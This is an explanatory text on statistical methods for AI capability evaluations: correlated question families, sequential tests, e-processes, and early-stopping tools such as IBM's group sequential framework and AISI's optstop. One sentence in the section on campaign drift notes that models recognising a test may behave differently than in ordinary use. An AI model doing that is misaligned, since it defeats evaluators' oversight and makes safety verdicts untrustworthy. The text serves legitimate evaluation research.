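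Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more questions gives a more precise estimate. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each, if differences between questions account for five times as much variance as inconsistency between attempts at the same question. However, the same paper includes a confidence interval formula that divides by the total number of attempts, which treats repeats as independent, a mistake Miller had warned against a year earlier.

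That formula can give an interval that is too narrow or too wide, depending on which problems the result is meant to cover. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems of the same kind. It was about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems themselves, because the formula treats stable differences in difficulty as random noise.

The UK AI Security Institute, for example, made 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra on one simulated network. Those attempts are good evidence of how often the model can break into that network, but they provide little more evidence about company networks in general than a single question would.

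### Error bars in small evaluations

Miller's clustered formula needs many question families. Didenko and colleagues cite a customary minimum of about 50, below which such formulas tend to understate the uncertainty. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual error bars when samples are large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these error bars on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller evaluations.

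Bowyer and colleagues then simulated questions in families. Neither the ordinary formula nor the clustered one gave reliable intervals in small evaluations. Only a hierarchical Bayesian model gave reliable intervals at every sample size. It gives each family its own success rate, scattered around the tested model's overall rate, and estimates the overall rate and the amount of scatter together. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method, because they generated the data from the same model that they used to analyse it. When they tried assumptions that did not match the data, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

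Better intervals alone do not make it safe to stop early, because they too are valid only for a single look at a sample of fixed size.

### Similar wording and linked outcomes

Many benchmarks have no labelled families. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2026, first released in October 2025), Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues looked for unlabelled families using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and are close together for texts with similar meanings. For 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, they calculated the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distances between neighbouring questions with the distances from random points to the nearest question. The statistic is about 0.5 for evenly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. All 15 scored above 0.6, and the highest scored 0.90.

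This is good evidence that questions in a benchmark resemble one another, but weak evidence that their outcomes are correlated. Two arithmetic problems can have nearly the same wording while one is much harder, or share only a step that the model always gets wrong. The statistic is also a poor measure of how strongly the questions cluster. Almost any collection of text would probably score above 0.5, because real sentences never fill the space of possible embeddings evenly, and the lowest score, 0.61, was for a set of copyright questions that Llewellyn and colleagues describe as falling into well-separated groups.

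Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, recorded which models passed each question and found that the patterns for different questions were more alike than chance would explain. Similarity in the questions' meaning accounted for part of this, but they think shared points of failure are more likely to be the main cause. However, their comparison is across models, and if some questions are hard for every model, the patterns will look alike even when the evaluator draws questions at random and the outcomes for any one model are i.i.d. To detect harmful dependence, an evaluator should check whether one model's results agree more often within a family than between families.

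Llewellyn and colleagues also propose a correction. It groups questions by embedding, treats the number of groups as unknown, assumes that all questions in a group have the same success rate, and averages the groups with equal weight. They tested it on four sets of attacks on language models, using two small models and 25 attempts per prompt. Its errors in predicting held-out results were 4% to 73% lower than those of standard methods, and its groups broadly matched human judgements. By this method's estimate, the usual approach overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

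For a capability verdict, the correction has two drawbacks. It weights every group equally, which changes what the score means, so the evaluator would have to choose the floor and concern rates again. Its intervals also cover only the groups already in the benchmark. On one set of attacks, the correction narrowed the interval for a success rate from 0.22–0.40 to 0.24–0.28, even though it had found fewer independent prompts. The narrower interval is reasonable for a verdict on those attacks, but a sequential test that used it to judge attacks in general would stop too soon.

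### What linked questions do to a sequential test

An analyst can recalculate an error bar later, but a test that stopped too early has already produced a verdict. In the five-benchmark design with equal weights, each benchmark has limits of +4.61 and −6.21, which should keep its chance of a false alarm below 1% and its chance of a miss below 0.2%. Suppose the questions in one benchmark come in families of five, and a model always passes or fails a whole family together. The evaluator runs the questions family by family and counts each one as independent.

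A passed family adds 5 × 0.693 = 3.47 to the running total, and a failed one subtracts 1.44. A model at the floor rate passes 20% of families. These are the three shortest paths to a false alarm:

| Families | Running total after each | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | 3.47, 6.93 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.0% |
| pass, fail, pass | 3.47, 2.03, 5.49 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2% |
| fail, pass, pass | −1.44, 2.03, 5.49 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% |

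Their combined probability is 10.4%, so the false-alarm rate is at least ten times the nominal limit. Counting longer paths as well raises the rate to about 25%. If all five benchmarks have such families, the chance of at least one false alarm in the battery is about 76% instead of 5%.

Misses also become more common. A model at the concern rate fails 60% of families, and the test clears it if it fails the first five, which happens 7.8% of the time. Longer sequences of results that also end in clearance raise the total miss rate to about 19%, almost a hundred times the nominal limit.

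The evaluator has counted the same evidence five times. Passing two families is only four times as probable at the concern rate as at the floor rate, and an alarm should require a ratio of at least 100.

Weaker correlation raises the false-alarm rate less. If the running total behaves like a random walk with small steps, a design effect of D raises the rate from its intended limit of α to roughly α^(1/D). For a limit of 1%, this gives about 2% at a design effect of 1.2, as in RACE-H, 10% at 2, and 22% at 3. The approximation overstates the rate when the steps are large. For the families of five above, it gives 40% instead of 25%.

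### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to ask one randomly chosen question from each family. If the evaluator also draws the families at random, the outcomes are i.i.d. again and the test takes no more trials than before, about 44 to raise an alarm and 68 to clear a model. But this requires a large question bank, because a cap of 200 trials needs 200 families, or 1,000 questions if each family has five. If families differ in size, the evaluator should draw larger ones more often, or the test will measure the average success rate across families instead of across questions.

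The evaluator can also run whole families and treat each as one unit, averaging its five steps in the log-likelihood ratio. The error limits then hold for any correlation within families, because Wald's guarantee only requires that the likelihood ratio for each step have an expected value of at most one at the floor rate, and the averaged step always meets that condition. The test needs about as many families as before, but five times as many trials. This makes sense mainly when the extra questions add little work, for instance because most of the work is in setting up the task.

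An evaluator who knows the correlation can save some of those trials by counting every question separately and multiplying both limits by the design effect. A hierarchical model is a more precise way to account for the correlation, because it calculates the probability of each number of passes in a family at the floor and concern rates. With a correlation of 0.5, a family with five passes adds 1.04 to the total instead of 3.47, and a family with none subtracts 0.58 instead of 1.44. The UK AI Security Institute has built an early-stopping tool on a hierarchical model.

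The table compares approximate average costs for families of five with a correlation of 0.5.

| Remedy | Trials to alarm | Trials to clear | Families needed to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per family | 44 | 68 | 68 |
| Family as the unit | 220 | 340 | 68 |
| Limits multiplied by the design effect | 132 | 204 | 41 |
| Hierarchical model | 128 | 185 | 37 |

The hierarchical model needs the fewest families, but its false-alarm rate rises if the evaluator assumes a correlation that is too low or too high. If the evaluator assumes 0.2 and the questions in a family always pass or fail together, the rate can reach about 6% instead of 1%. If the evaluator assumes 0.5 and the questions are independent, it rises to about 30%, because at a correlation of 0.5 a tested model that lacks the capability should fail most families completely, so even one pass in five counts as slight evidence that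 the capability is present. Multiplying the limits by too large a design effect only wastes trials, so that method is safer when the correlation is uncertain.

A pilot can narrow the uncertainty about how correlated repeated attempts are. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half the problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. For completed runs, Chandrahas's *evalci* software (2026) resamples whole families, so that repeated attempts or questions about a shared passage don't make the results look more certain than they are.

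Asking one question per family is the best default when there are enough families, because it needs the fewest trials and no estimate of the correlation. In this design, clearing a harmless model takes 68 trials on average, so a bank of 200 questions in 40 families has too few families. Repeating the same questions would add little, so the evaluator has to write new families, accept wider error limits or report many benchmarks as undecided. All these remedies assume that the families are independent and that the model's success rate does not drift during testing.

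## Tests that need less than i.i.d.: betting and e-processes

The limit on false alarms doesn't require independent trials or a constant success rate. It holds under a weaker condition, which is easiest to derive by treating the test as a series of bets.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

A hypothetical bettor starts with one unit of money and bets before each trial that the model will pass. The odds are fair for a model that passes 20% of the time, so a winning bet earns a profit of four times the stake. The bettor always stakes a quarter of their current wealth, so a pass doubles their wealth and a fail reduces it to 75% of what it was.

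With a floor rate of 0.2 and a concern rate of 0.4, Wald's likelihood ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.2 = 2 after each success and by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after each failure. These are the same factors that multiply the bettor's wealth, so the likelihood ratio is that wealth and the log-likelihood ratio is its logarithm.

If the model's pass rate is exactly 20%, each trial multiplies the wealth by an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that never falls below zero and, when the null hypothesis is true, averages at most one under any such stopping rule. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use e-processes to test AI systems in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, and the likelihood ratio is the simplest of those they use.

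By Ville's inequality (1939), an e-process has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α when the null hypothesis is true. For α = 5%, suppose that many bettors each start a fair game with one unit and stop if they reach 20. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average across all bettors would be more than one unit even if everyone else lost everything, which a fair game does not allow.

A verdict of "absent" needs a second bettor, who bets on fails at odds that are fair for a model with a 40% pass rate. This bettor's wealth is the reciprocal of the first bettor's, so it reaches 1/β when the likelihood ratio falls to β. Wald's test stops when either bettor's wealth reaches its threshold, and the verdict is the one that bettor was testing for.

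Staking a quarter of one's wealth is the best choice only if the true pass rate is near 0.4. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), Khosravi and Huo avoid relying on one stake by averaging the wealth of five bettors, who stake between 3% and 50% of their wealth each time. The average is still an e-process and is always at least a fifth of the most successful bettor's wealth. Averaging therefore lowers log wealth by at most log 5, or 1.61, relative to that bettor, which takes about 15 extra trials to make up at the usual floor and concern rates.

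### The condition on each trial

Suppose the model has a chance q of passing the next trial, given all earlier results. The average multiplier for that trial is 0.75 + 1.25q, which is at most one when q is at most 0.2. The false-alarm limit therefore requires only that q never exceeds p0, so q can vary from question to question and depend on earlier results. The limit on misses likewise requires only that q never falls below p1.

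The table applies the false-alarm condition to several cases. In the third, a fifth of the questions have an 80% chance of a pass and the rest have a 5% chance, so the average is still 20%.

| Situation | Highest chance of a pass, given the past | Average multiplier on that trial | Does the proof still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a large pool with an average of 20% | 20% | 1.00 | yes |
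| Questions with chances between 5% and 20%, in any order | 20% | 1.00 | yes |
| Easiest questions first, with an average of 20% | 80% | 1.75 | no |
| Family with a correlation of 0.5, after one pass | 60% | 1.50 | no |
| Family that always passes or fails together, after one pass | 100% | 2.00 | no |

Differences in difficulty are harmless as long as the chance of passing even the easiest question is at or below the floor rate. A family of correlated questions is harmful even if each has a 20% chance of a pass at the outset, because a pass on one makes the next bet favourable. A fail makes it unfavourable, but the bettor has less money at stake by then. With a correlation of 0.5, a family of two questions raises the average wealth from 1 to 1.125.

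A small question bank breaks the condition in a milder way. If a model can solve 20 of 100 questions and fails the first 20, its chance of passing the next one is 25%. The evaluator can make the bet fair again by lowering the odds from 4:1 to 3:1. Khosravi and Huo make this kind of adjustment after every question when they compare models on a fixed benchmark with the questions in random order.

Another option is to check the evidence only after each complete run of the bank. In the easiest-first case with 100 questions, the average wealth reaches about 72,000 after the 20 easy questions but falls to 0.004 by the end. If outcomes on different questions are independent and the average pass rate is at or below the floor, the average wealth after a full run can't exceed one. This holds because the bettor stakes the same share of wealth on every question, so gains on easy questions can't outweigh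 losses on hard ones.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a method called BB-EDGE on a similar principle in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. It groups related questions, such as the turns of one conversation, into blocks. Questions within a block can depend on each other in any way, but the blocks have to be independent. If the evaluator can't justify that assumption, they can treat each complete run as one block, though this can be very slow. On a tool-use benchmark, BB-EDGE identified the four best of ten models after four runs, while the one-block version had not done so after 20.

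### Dependence between benchmarks

Under the intersection rule, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to α/K for each capability the model lacks. The Bonferroni bound (also called the union bound) then keeps the total chance of a false alarm within α, however the benchmarks depend on one another. The condition on each trial therefore involves only that benchmark's own earlier results.

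Dependence still affects the pattern of errors. Suppose ten benchmarks, all testing for capabilities the model lacks, always gave identical outcomes. At most one battery in 200 would then contain a false alarm, compared with a limit of one in 20, but any battery with one false alarm would have all ten.

The proof for the gap rule does need independence, because the rule compares an absent capability with a present one. Suppose an evaluator knows that exactly one of two benchmarks has a signal and sets the error limit at 5%. At the usual rates, testing stops when one benchmark is four passes ahead. If the outcomes are independent, the rule selects the wrong benchmark in 1.9% of batteries.

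Now suppose the model never passes both benchmarks in the same round, perhaps because the two tasks share a token budget that is only enough for one. The pass rates are still 20% and 40%, but the wrong benchmark wins in 5.9% of batteries, which is above the limit. With the opposite kind of dependence, where the model passes the benchmark without a signal only in rounds when it also passes the other, the wrong benchmark can never get ahead.

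The optimality results of Song and Fellouris also assume independence, because they calculate the minimum number of trials by adding up the information from separate benchmarks. Dey and Bhandari (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing Procedures under Dependence*, extended them to normally distributed streams with the same pairwise correlation, ρ. When the evaluator knows the exact number of signals, the leading term of the minimum is multiplied by 1 − ρ. The correlation comes from a random disturbance that affects all the streams equally in each round, so subtracting one stream from another cancels it and leaves less noise in the comparison.

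The simulation had 20 streams, and signals in three of them raised the mean by half a standard deviation. At an error rate of 1%, the leading term is about 17 rounds for a correlation of 0.1, 9 for 0.5 and 2 for 0.9. The simulated averages also fell as the correlation rose, but they approached the leading term more slowly at high correlations.

Dey and Bhandari give the same factor for an evaluator who knows only bounds on the number of signals. The factor can't be exact for a finite battery, because the other streams give only an estimate of the shared disturbance. With ten streams and a correlation of 0.5, the true minimum is at least 10% higher than their formula gives.

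This result is unlikely to help an AI evaluator much, because benchmark outcomes are usually pass or fail, their correlations differ from pair to pair, and the clearest saving requires knowing how many capabilities the model has.

### When conditions change during a campaign

An evaluation campaign can last for days or weeks, and the chance of a pass may change during that time. Engineers add tools, rewrite prompts or raise the token budget (the limit on how much text the model can process on a task). A provider may put a new version of the model behind an unchanged name. A crashed grader or an expired password can turn passes into fails on several benchmarks at once. Gao and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds are not independent if they share a cache, the provider's internal state or a source of randomness in the grading. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently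 in it than in ordinary use.

When the pass rate drifts, an alarm is evidence that the chance of a pass was above p0 on at least one trial, which is still useful to a company that wants to know whether any available set-up brings out the capability. A verdict of "absent" is evidence only that the chance was below p1 at some point, which a temporary fault can cause. In the five-benchmark design with equal weights, if a shared testing environment is broken from the start, the evaluator can clear a very capable model on all five benchmarks after 22 fails on each. The union bound gives no protection, because each benchmark's error bound holds only if the chance of a pass stays at or above p1, and the fault breaks that condition on all five.

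The order of the changes also matters. Suppose new tools raise a model's pass rate on one benchmark from 10% to 50%. If the engineers plan to introduce the tools after 50 trials, the test will usually have cleared the model by then, since clearing it takes about 33 trials on average at a 10% pass rate. If they introduce the tools at the start, the test will almost always raise an alarm.

The simplest solution is to fix the set-up before the first trial. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can give each set-up its own bettor. For alarms, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues divide the starting money among bettors who begin at different times. The sum of the bettors' wealth is also an e-process. If two set-ups each get half the money, an alarm takes about seven more trials.

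The evaluator can declare the capability absent under every set-up only after clearing each one separately, which takes about 68 trials per set-up. The evaluator does not need to split the allowance for misses among the set-ups, for the reason Berger gave in the upholstery example. The evaluator can discard trials spoiled by a fault, but only under a rule that ignores whether the model passed. Including a few tasks that the model can certainly solve would help expose a broken set-up early.

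### Choosing tasks while the test runs

Testers often look at the first results and then concentrate on the areas where a system seems weak. This makes an ordinary average meaningless, but it doesn't break an e-process. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues designed a test for this way of working. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system's success rate is below a threshold, q. They then test two "dueling" null hypotheses:

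- **The model's null hypothesis** is that the system has no failure mode.
- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that the auditor's search will reach a failure mode within a budget of m cases, and that every later choice will also be a failure mode.

The system fails the audit if the evaluator rejects the model's hypothesis, and passes this particular audit if the evaluator rejects the auditor's hypothesis. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the evaluator can test each at 5% and still have at most a 5% chance of a wrong rejection.

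If the system has no failure mode, its chance of success on the next case is at least q whichever group the auditor picks. This is the condition on each trial with passes and fails reversed. The bound holds only if the auditor draws the case at random from the chosen group, so the guarantee does not cover the result when an expert writes one especially difficult question instead.

In one experiment, the system answered graduate-level science questions and had an artificial weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 observations to prove it. Another experiment used an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the threshold of 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Without being told the categories, an adaptive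 auditor learned to concentrate on those with low agreement.

The figure of as few as 20 observations depends on the failure being large and the search being directed at the cases where it occurs. By Wald's formula, an auditor who drew only from cases with a 58% agreement rate would need about 17 of them to reject a threshold of 83% at the 5% level. With a 75% agreement rate, the auditor would need about 147.

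A pass takes longer, because no test can soundly declare one while the auditor might still find a failure. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues proved that before the budget of m cases runs out, a valid test can reject the auditor's hypothesis no more often than the permitted error rate, even when the hypothesis is false. A pass also means little if the auditor is weak. In the experiments, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that did have a failure mode. Those verdicts would have been wrong as statements about the systems, although they were correct about the audits. A pass becomes evidence that a system has no failure mode only if the auditor is certain to find any existing failure eventually, and then only as the budget grows without limit.

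Of the 2026 systems, this framework comes closest to testing a capability threshold, although its threshold is for poor performance. If passes and fails were reversed, the null hypothesis would be that the model has no sizeable class of tasks on which its success rate exceeds p0. An evaluator could then follow up on early successes, for example by giving the model more tasks of the kind it has just solved, without raising the false-alarm rate.

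### Ranking models

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SERPANT, a system for ranking models when people choose the better of two models' answers. For each ordered pair of models, SERPANT uses an e-process to test the null hypothesis that the first is not better than the second. It limits the chance of making any false ranking claim, however often the evaluator checks the results. It picks the next comparison as in a tournament, so that human judges spend their time on the models that are hardest to separate. It can also identify the k best models.

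This control requires much more evidence when there are many models. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT applies a Bonferroni correction over all ordered pairs of models. Ten models form 90 such pairs, so at a 5% error rate a claim requires a wealth of 1,800 instead of 20, which is 2.5 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale.

Khosravi and Huo reduce this loss with a method for models that all answer the same questions. It starts with every possible ordering of the models and discards an ordering when bets that should fail if it is correct have done too well on average. In its exact form, the method supports every claim that the Bonferroni correction supports and sometimes more. The questions must come in random order or be i.i.d. draws from a larger population, but the models' scores on a question can depend on one another in any way. Their simulation of six equally accurate models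 shows why such methods are needed. When an evaluator checked ordinary rank intervals 200 times, at least one false claim appeared in 30% to 51% of runs, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

SERPANT assumes a stream of independent comparisons. Gao and colleagues adapted it to fixed benchmarks, which is not its intended use, and tested it in simulations. It stayed within its error limit when questions were i.i.d., but could exceed the limit when questions within a block were related or when two models with the same average did well on different questions. BB-EDGE stayed within the limit in all these cases. On a benchmark of school mathematics, BB-EDGE settled 41 of the 45 comparisons between ten models after two complete runs. Two runs is few, but they still required more than 26,000 answers.

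Small differences can remain unproven. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Rui Gao compared four ways of getting answers from a language model under time limits. The strongest comparison reached an e-value (the bettor's final wealth) of 3.675, below the threshold of 20, or 1,440 after correcting for all the comparisons. The two methods in that comparison had different results on only three of 120 prompts. Each such prompt can at most double a bettor's wealth at even odds, so three could raise it from 1 to at most 8 under any betting strategy. The result was inconclusive more because the methods differed on so few prompts than because repeated checking reduced the test's power.

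None of these rankings shows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because all the ranked models may be harmless or all may be dangerous. A ranking would help only if a company defined its threshold by comparison with an older model.

### Estimating a score with fewer questions

An evaluator can also use e-processes to estimate a model's average score. For each possible average, a bettor bets against the null hypothesis that it is the true one. The averages whose bettors' wealth has not yet reached 1/α form a confidence interval that stays valid at every look.

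*CELEUS* (2026), by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, applies this to a fixed pool of questions on which the model's answers don't vary. A smaller model predicts which answers are wrong, and the evaluator is more likely to grade the answers where the prediction is least certain. Correcting for the unequal chances of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. The evaluator stops when the interval is narrow enough, which means 5 percentage points in the main experiments.

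| Pool | Questions in the pool | Graded with random selection | Graded with CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The savings are 54% to 62%. In a separate simulation, the intervals missed the true score 2.1% of the time, within the 5% limit. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time, because it used the same data to group the questions and to calculate the interval.

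CELEUS reduces the number of answers that someone has to grade, but the model must still answer every question in the pool before the selection begins. The method therefore suits an evaluation in which biologists judge long answers, but it saves nothing on a cyberattack benchmark where running the model is the main expense.

The method also needs a large pool of questions for its result to apply to questions outside the pool. The interval includes an allowance for this, which depends on the pool's size. With 200 questions, the interval is at least 21 percentage points wide even after grading all of them, and a width of 5 points requires more than 3,500 questions. *CELEUS* does not cover changes in the kind of question over time, which it leaves to future work.

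Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reduce the number of questions a new model must answer. They use older models' results on the same benchmark to predict the new model's chance of passing each question. The predictions guide which questions to ask and how much to bet. The method assumes that outcomes on different questions are independent, but not that the predictions are right. A bad prediction makes the evaluation longer, but the error limit still holds, as it does with a badly chosen weight in Bose and Bartroff's tests.

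In tests of several selection rules on synthetic benchmarks of 500 questions, no rule was best in every case. Choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive, partly because rarely chosen questions force the bettor to make small bets, since each result from such a question counts heavily in the estimate. The evaluation also took longer when the new model differed more from the older ones. This is a serious drawback for a capability battery, because a new model that is suddenly much better is the case evaluators most need to catch.

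Neither method tests a capability threshold directly, but an evaluator can use their intervals to do so. The capability counts as present once the whole interval is above p0, and as absent once the whole interval is below p1. If the whole interval lies between p0 and p1, the evaluator can stop and conclude that the model is in the indifference zone, a finding Wald's test cannot give. This extra information requires more evidence. In CELEUS, for example, half of each bettor's starting money goes on the score being higher than the candidate value and half on it being lower. A verdict about one side of a threshold uses only one of these halves, so reaching it takes additional evidence equivalent to about seven extra trials in Wald's test.

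## Two early-stopping tools tried on AI benchmarks

In 2026, researchers at IBM and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tools for ending AI evaluations early and measured the savings on real benchmarks. The largest savings come from stopping once a score is precise enough. A capability battery needs a different rule, which ends testing once it is safe to conclude that a capability is present or absent.

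### IBM's planned looks

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a group sequential test, a design common in clinical trials. The evaluator checks the results after each batch of questions instead of after each question. To compare two models, the evaluator divides the difference between their average scores by its standard error and stops if the result exceeds a critical value.

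For a single look and a 5% error rate, the critical value is 1.96. Pocock's method (1977) uses the same higher value at every look, just high enough to keep the false-positive rate over all the planned looks at 5%. A higher critical value widens the confidence interval around a score, so the evaluator needs more questions to reach the same width at the last look.

| Planned looks | Critical value | Questions needed for the same width |
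|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 times as many |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.5 times as many |
| 10 | 2.56 | 1.7 times as many |

In the IBM experiments, the first look at the results comes after 600 questions, with another after every further 100. The method assumes that observations are independent, that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed, and that the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that i.i.d. assumptions may fail in practice. If questions are related, the intervals would be too narrow by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

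The framework offers six stopping rules:

| Rule | Testing stops when |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | the difference between two models is statistically significant |
| Equivalence margin | the difference is small enough to ignore |
| Threshold crossing | a model's score is clearly above or below a set value |
| Futility | a meaningful difference has become unlikely |
| Precision | the confidence interval is narrow enough |
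| Diminishing returns | another batch would barely narrow the interval |

The first three rules end in a verdict, and the last two end in an estimate. Threshold crossing is the rule closest to a capability test. Futility stopping can increase the number of missed capabilities, but it can't add false alarms, because it only ends tests that have not raised one. An evaluator who takes a futility stop to mean that the capability is absent therefore needs a separate limit on misses.

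Arviv and colleagues state that the evaluator can stop for any reason without losing the guarantee. This is true of intervals that use Pocock's critical value, if the evaluator looks only at the planned times. With 95% probability, all of those intervals contain the true value, so the guarantee holds whichever one the evaluator stops at.

### What the 80% and 44% savings measure

The data come from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which has results for 206 vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) on 31 benchmarks. The paper's list of datasets contains six of these benchmarks, and a full run has about 14,400 questions. A model's overall score is the mean of its average scores on the individual benchmarks.

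| Half-width of the 95% interval | Share of the questions needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 15% |
| 2.5 points | 20% |
| 2 points | 30% |
| 1.5 points | about 50% |
| 1.35 points | 100% |

An evaluator who accepts a half-width of 2.5 points therefore saves 80%, mostly by accepting an interval almost twice as wide as the full run's. A fixed 20% sample would have saved as much and given a slightly narrower interval, because a single look needs no correction. The sequential design is useful because the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance how variable the scores will be.

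The diminishing-returns rule saved 44% and lost only 0.132 points of precision. Arviv and colleagues explain that small, variable datasets contribute most of the uncertainty in an equally weighted average. The largest of the six datasets has 7,299 questions, half the total, and the three smallest have about 1,000 each. If scores are equally variable on all six, the three smallest account for 73% of the variance of the overall score and the largest for 3%.

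After the small datasets run out, further questions from the large ones barely narrow the interval. If each batch draws evenly from the datasets that still have questions, the interval after 8,000 questions should be 8% wider than after the full run, which fits the reported widths of 2.9 and 2.7 points. The 44% saving therefore comes mostly from one oversized dataset in a combined score. A battery with a separate verdict for each benchmark would not have this source of savings.

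In one experiment, the evaluator discarded models that scored below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. The discard rule removed 86 of the 206 models early and cut the share of questions used from 50% to 30%, but the paper gives no error rate for the discards.

### Comparing and ranking models

Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. Their test separated 76% of the pairs. When two models differed by more than 2 points, it usually saved at least 60% of the questions, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. Many of these close comparisons ended sooner when the evaluator could declare two models equivalent if they were within 2 points.

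A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated only 55% of the pairs. But the sequential test could continue to 14,400 questions when the result was unclear, so the two methods did not have the same question limit. The comparison does show the value of continuing when a small sample is inconclusive.

In a ranking experiment with five of the top 15 models, the framework used 60% of the questions, again with a 2-point equivalence margin. On average, 2.4 of the 20 comparisons per run stayed unresolved and used the full benchmark. In another experiment, testing whether a new model was at least 2 points better than an old one took 63% of the questions.

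Pocock's critical values correct for repeated looks at one comparison, but not for making many comparisons. Arviv and colleagues say that multiple comparisons require a further correction, which they omit for simplicity. If five models are equally good and the evaluator compares every pair once at a two-sided 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 29%. AdaStop, which Arviv and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work, includes such a correction, as does the leaderboard method of Gao and colleagues. Adding a correction to the IBM framework would reduce the 40% saving.

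Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and also find that sequential methods save the most testing on clear cases, while models with similar scores may need almost the full benchmark. Testing in stages can also take longer, since the evaluator has to wait for one batch before deciding whether to run the next.

### How optstop decides to stop

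AISI's tool, optstop, works with Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software. AISI's *Early Stopping* documentation describes how an add-on can tell Inspect to skip questions or repeats, for example when a model has already answered a question consistently several times. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, sets out the statistics behind optstop, which apply at two levels:

1. **Question level.** After each repeat, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval for the model's success rate on that question. When the interval is narrower than a set width, the remaining repeats are unnecessary.
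2. **Task level.** At regular intervals, a hierarchical Bayesian model combines all the questions in a task, treating the repeats of each question as a family. When the interval for the average success rate is narrow enough, optstop ends the whole task.

A second rule can end the test if an interval narrows too slowly. It fits a line through the most recent interval widths and stops the test when the slope is close to zero. The interval may still be wide at that point, so the capability verdict could be "undecided".

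Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With a target of 5 percentage points, the actual interval must then be narrower than 1 point.

The method assumes that questions within a task are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Evaluators should therefore shuffle the questions, which Inspect does not do by default.

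AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends introducing optstop gradually. An evaluator can first apply it to completed results, then use a "shadow mode" that runs every planned trial and records where optstop would have stopped, and only then let it end tests early.

### The nine-cell experiment

Pilditch tested optstop in shadow mode on nine combinations of score type and performance level. Each combination had about 200 questions repeated ten times, for a total of about 2,000 planned trials, and a target width of 5 points.

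| Score type | Benchmarks and models | Trials saved | Average change in score (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | mathematics, science and general knowledge, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 59–84% | 0.006 |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | writing, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57–92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | the same writing tasks and model | 93–97% | 0.011 |

Across all nine cells, the average saving was 81%, and the average change in score was 0.006, with a maximum of 0.022. Pass/fail scores, the most common kind in capability tests, had the lowest average saving, 73%, because a pass or fail carries less information than a detailed score.

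The percentage savings are measured against a plan of ten repeats per question, so asking each of the 200 questions once would already save 90%. On the science benchmark, where GPT-4o passed about half the time, optstop stopped after 815 trials, or about four passes through the questions. In a smaller test with 100 questions and five repeats, optstop saved 52% and 46% on two pass/fail benchmarks at the same target width. A capability test with a dozen expensive attempts has far fewer trials to cut.

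#### Did the stopped runs give the same answer?

For each cell, Pilditch compared every question's average score in the full run with its score in the stopped run. The runs counted as equivalent if a 94% interval for the mean difference lay entirely within a band of ±0.02 for pass/fail and continuous scores, or ±0.1 on the ten-point scale. Six cells met this standard, three were undecided, and none showed a clear difference. With a band of ±0.05, two of the undecided cells also passed.

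In a pooled analysis of all nine cells, the average effect of stopping was 0.0003, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.003. This is good evidence that optstop does not systematically raise or lower scores, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of any one run, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The stopped run is part of the full run, so the two share data and tend to agree. The question-by-question comparison also leaves out questions the stopped run never reached, 146 of the 200 in one cell.

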